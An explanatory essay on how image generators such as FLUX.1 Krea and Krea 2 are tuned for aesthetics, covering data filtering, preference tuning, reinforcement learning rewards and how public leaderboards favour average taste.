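*The rise of opinionated models* includes a small informal test. Its writer had the language model Claude describe three photographs, then gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and OpenAI's generator. OpenAI's pictures matched the descriptions more closely, but the writer preferred Krea's. The writer counted the shiny skin and strongly blurred background in OpenAI's portrait as signs of the AI look. However, Claude's description included a "soft bokeh effect" (a blurred background), so the blur followed the prompt.

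Guo and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that FLUX.1 Krea followed more of their requests for ugly pictures than FLUX.1-dev did. Krea's tuning evidently didn't make the model produce pretty pictures regardless of the prompt, but the model's rawer base may explain the gap better than Krea's choice of taste. A direct test would be to tune two copies of one base model, one on a single person's choices and the other on the same number of choices from many people, and then ask new raters which pictures look AI-generated.

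### Krea 2: from one taste to many

FLUX.1 Krea replaced the common default style with one its makers considered better. Lee, Millon and colleagues say in *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026) that image models have converged on a narrow set of default styles, and that Krea's next generator, Krea 2, should let users explore many.

Lee and colleagues argue that an aesthetic filter on training data may discard a blurred photograph even when the blur is deliberate. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), Lee adds that a picture in the style of an old television screen scores badly as a photograph but may be what an artist wants. Krea still uses aesthetic and quality scores in the later, high-resolution stages of training, but only to remove extremely poor images, never to train more heavily on high-scoring ones. It also keeps AI-generated images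 out of the initial training data, because even a small share of them affected the model's style.

Lee and colleagues report that a small set of hand-picked images helped correct high saturation and poor texture, which were common in earlier versions of their model. Those versions had no preference tuning or reinforcement learning, and their training data was only lightly filtered for aesthetics. So oversaturated colour can occur without a reward or strong aesthetic filtering. Guidance remains a possible cause, because they don't give the settings at which they saw the problem.

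After the hand-picked images, Krea tuned the model on preferences, using automatically generated pairs first and then choices by its own staff. This revealed a weakness in DPO, which rewards a generator for improving more on the chosen image than on the rejected one. If the gain is −0.1 on the chosen image and −0.5 on the rejected one, the difference is 0.4 and the loss falls, although the generator has become worse at both. Lee and colleagues saw this happen with several datasets, and saw fine-grained artifacts develop in the images, so they added a second term to the loss to limit the drift.

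The last stage was reinforcement learning with four rewards, for aesthetics, prompt following, written text and structural faults. Lee and colleagues call the aesthetic reward the main driver. They added the structural-fault reward after training on aesthetics and prompt following alone produced pictures that looked fine at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General VLM judges often missed these faults. Hong's team had built ArtifactReward for the same reason.

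Krea calls its aesthetic reward "pointwise", meaning that the model scores one image at a time, although it learned from choices between two images. Xu and colleagues use the word differently.

| Reward | Human labels | Images the model sees at once | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ratings | ratings of single images | one | adopted |
| Qwen, comparisons | choices between two images | one | rejected |
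| Krea 2, Bradley-Terry | choices between two images | one | adopted |
| Krea 2, VLM judge | choices between two images | two | rejected |

Krea thus adopted the kind of reward that Qwen rejected. Both options Krea considered used comparisons, and it chose the faster one, so its decision isn't evidence against ratings. The companies also disagree about guidance. Krea left it out of reinforcement learning and reports quick improvement, while Qwen's generator lost its range of styles when Qwen did the same. The companies used different generators and rewards, so both may be right about their own systems.

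Krea 2 uses a separate language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones. This model tended to settle on a single safe style that scored well, so Lee and colleagues gave it a separate reward for differences between the images in a group. When they gradually reduced this reward during training, variety soon disappeared, so they kept it throughout.

The larger version of Krea 2 may show a similar trade-off. According to Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large*, the large model had "softer post-training" than the medium one and makes rawer, more textured pictures. It is also more than twice the size, so the softer post-training may not be the reason for the difference.

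Other companies have said more about their methods than about taste. ByteDance's Seedream 2.0 (2025) also had separate rewards for prompt matching, aesthetics and text rendering, and Seedream 3.0 switched to VLM scorers, the largest with more than 20 billion parameters. Tencent's report on HunyuanImage 3.0 (2025) lists among the model's training stages SRPO, Shen and colleagues' method that scores each image with two sets of words.

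### How leaderboards favour the average taste

Developers advertise their places on public leaderboards. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (December 2026) announces a rise of 14 places over FLUX 3 Image in third-party Elo rankings. Krea also advertises its rank, even though it objects to averaged taste. Its technical report places Krea 2 second among models from independent laboratories on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, while its code repository claims first place, though both may have been true at different times.

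A leaderboard combines everyone's votes into one rating, so the case of the three users applies to it. A generator that always makes the inoffensive picture beats each of the three specialists in two thirds of their contests, a lead of 120 Elo points. That is more than Qwen's generator gained from all its reinforcement learning. A developer who wants a high rank therefore has a reason to aim for pictures that most people find acceptable.

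Voters also see only one picture from each generator at a time, so a generator isn't penalized for making similar pictures. In his talk, Lee showed four pictures from Krea 2 for the prompt "burning skull", all different, and four from an OpenAI model, all orange skulls in similar positions. Each orange skull might win its vote, and no voter would know that the other three looked much like it. Irrelevant preferences, such as one for attractive faces, can also affect rankings, as Mannering's team showed with a simulated leaderboard. Votes can then become training data for preference models, as those from the Arena leaderboard have.

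This is an argument about incentives, and none of these companies says it changed the look of its pictures to win votes. Krea 2's high rank suggests that a model built for variety can still do well. Voters also favor readable text and correct hands, which people want whatever their taste.

To avoid a common default aesthetic, Krea's founders, Perez and Rodriguez, promise in *A New Krea* to build models that learn each user's aesthetic preferences and improve with use. An ordinary leaderboard would capture little of this benefit, because voters judge images made for someone else's prompt by a generator that has no information about them.
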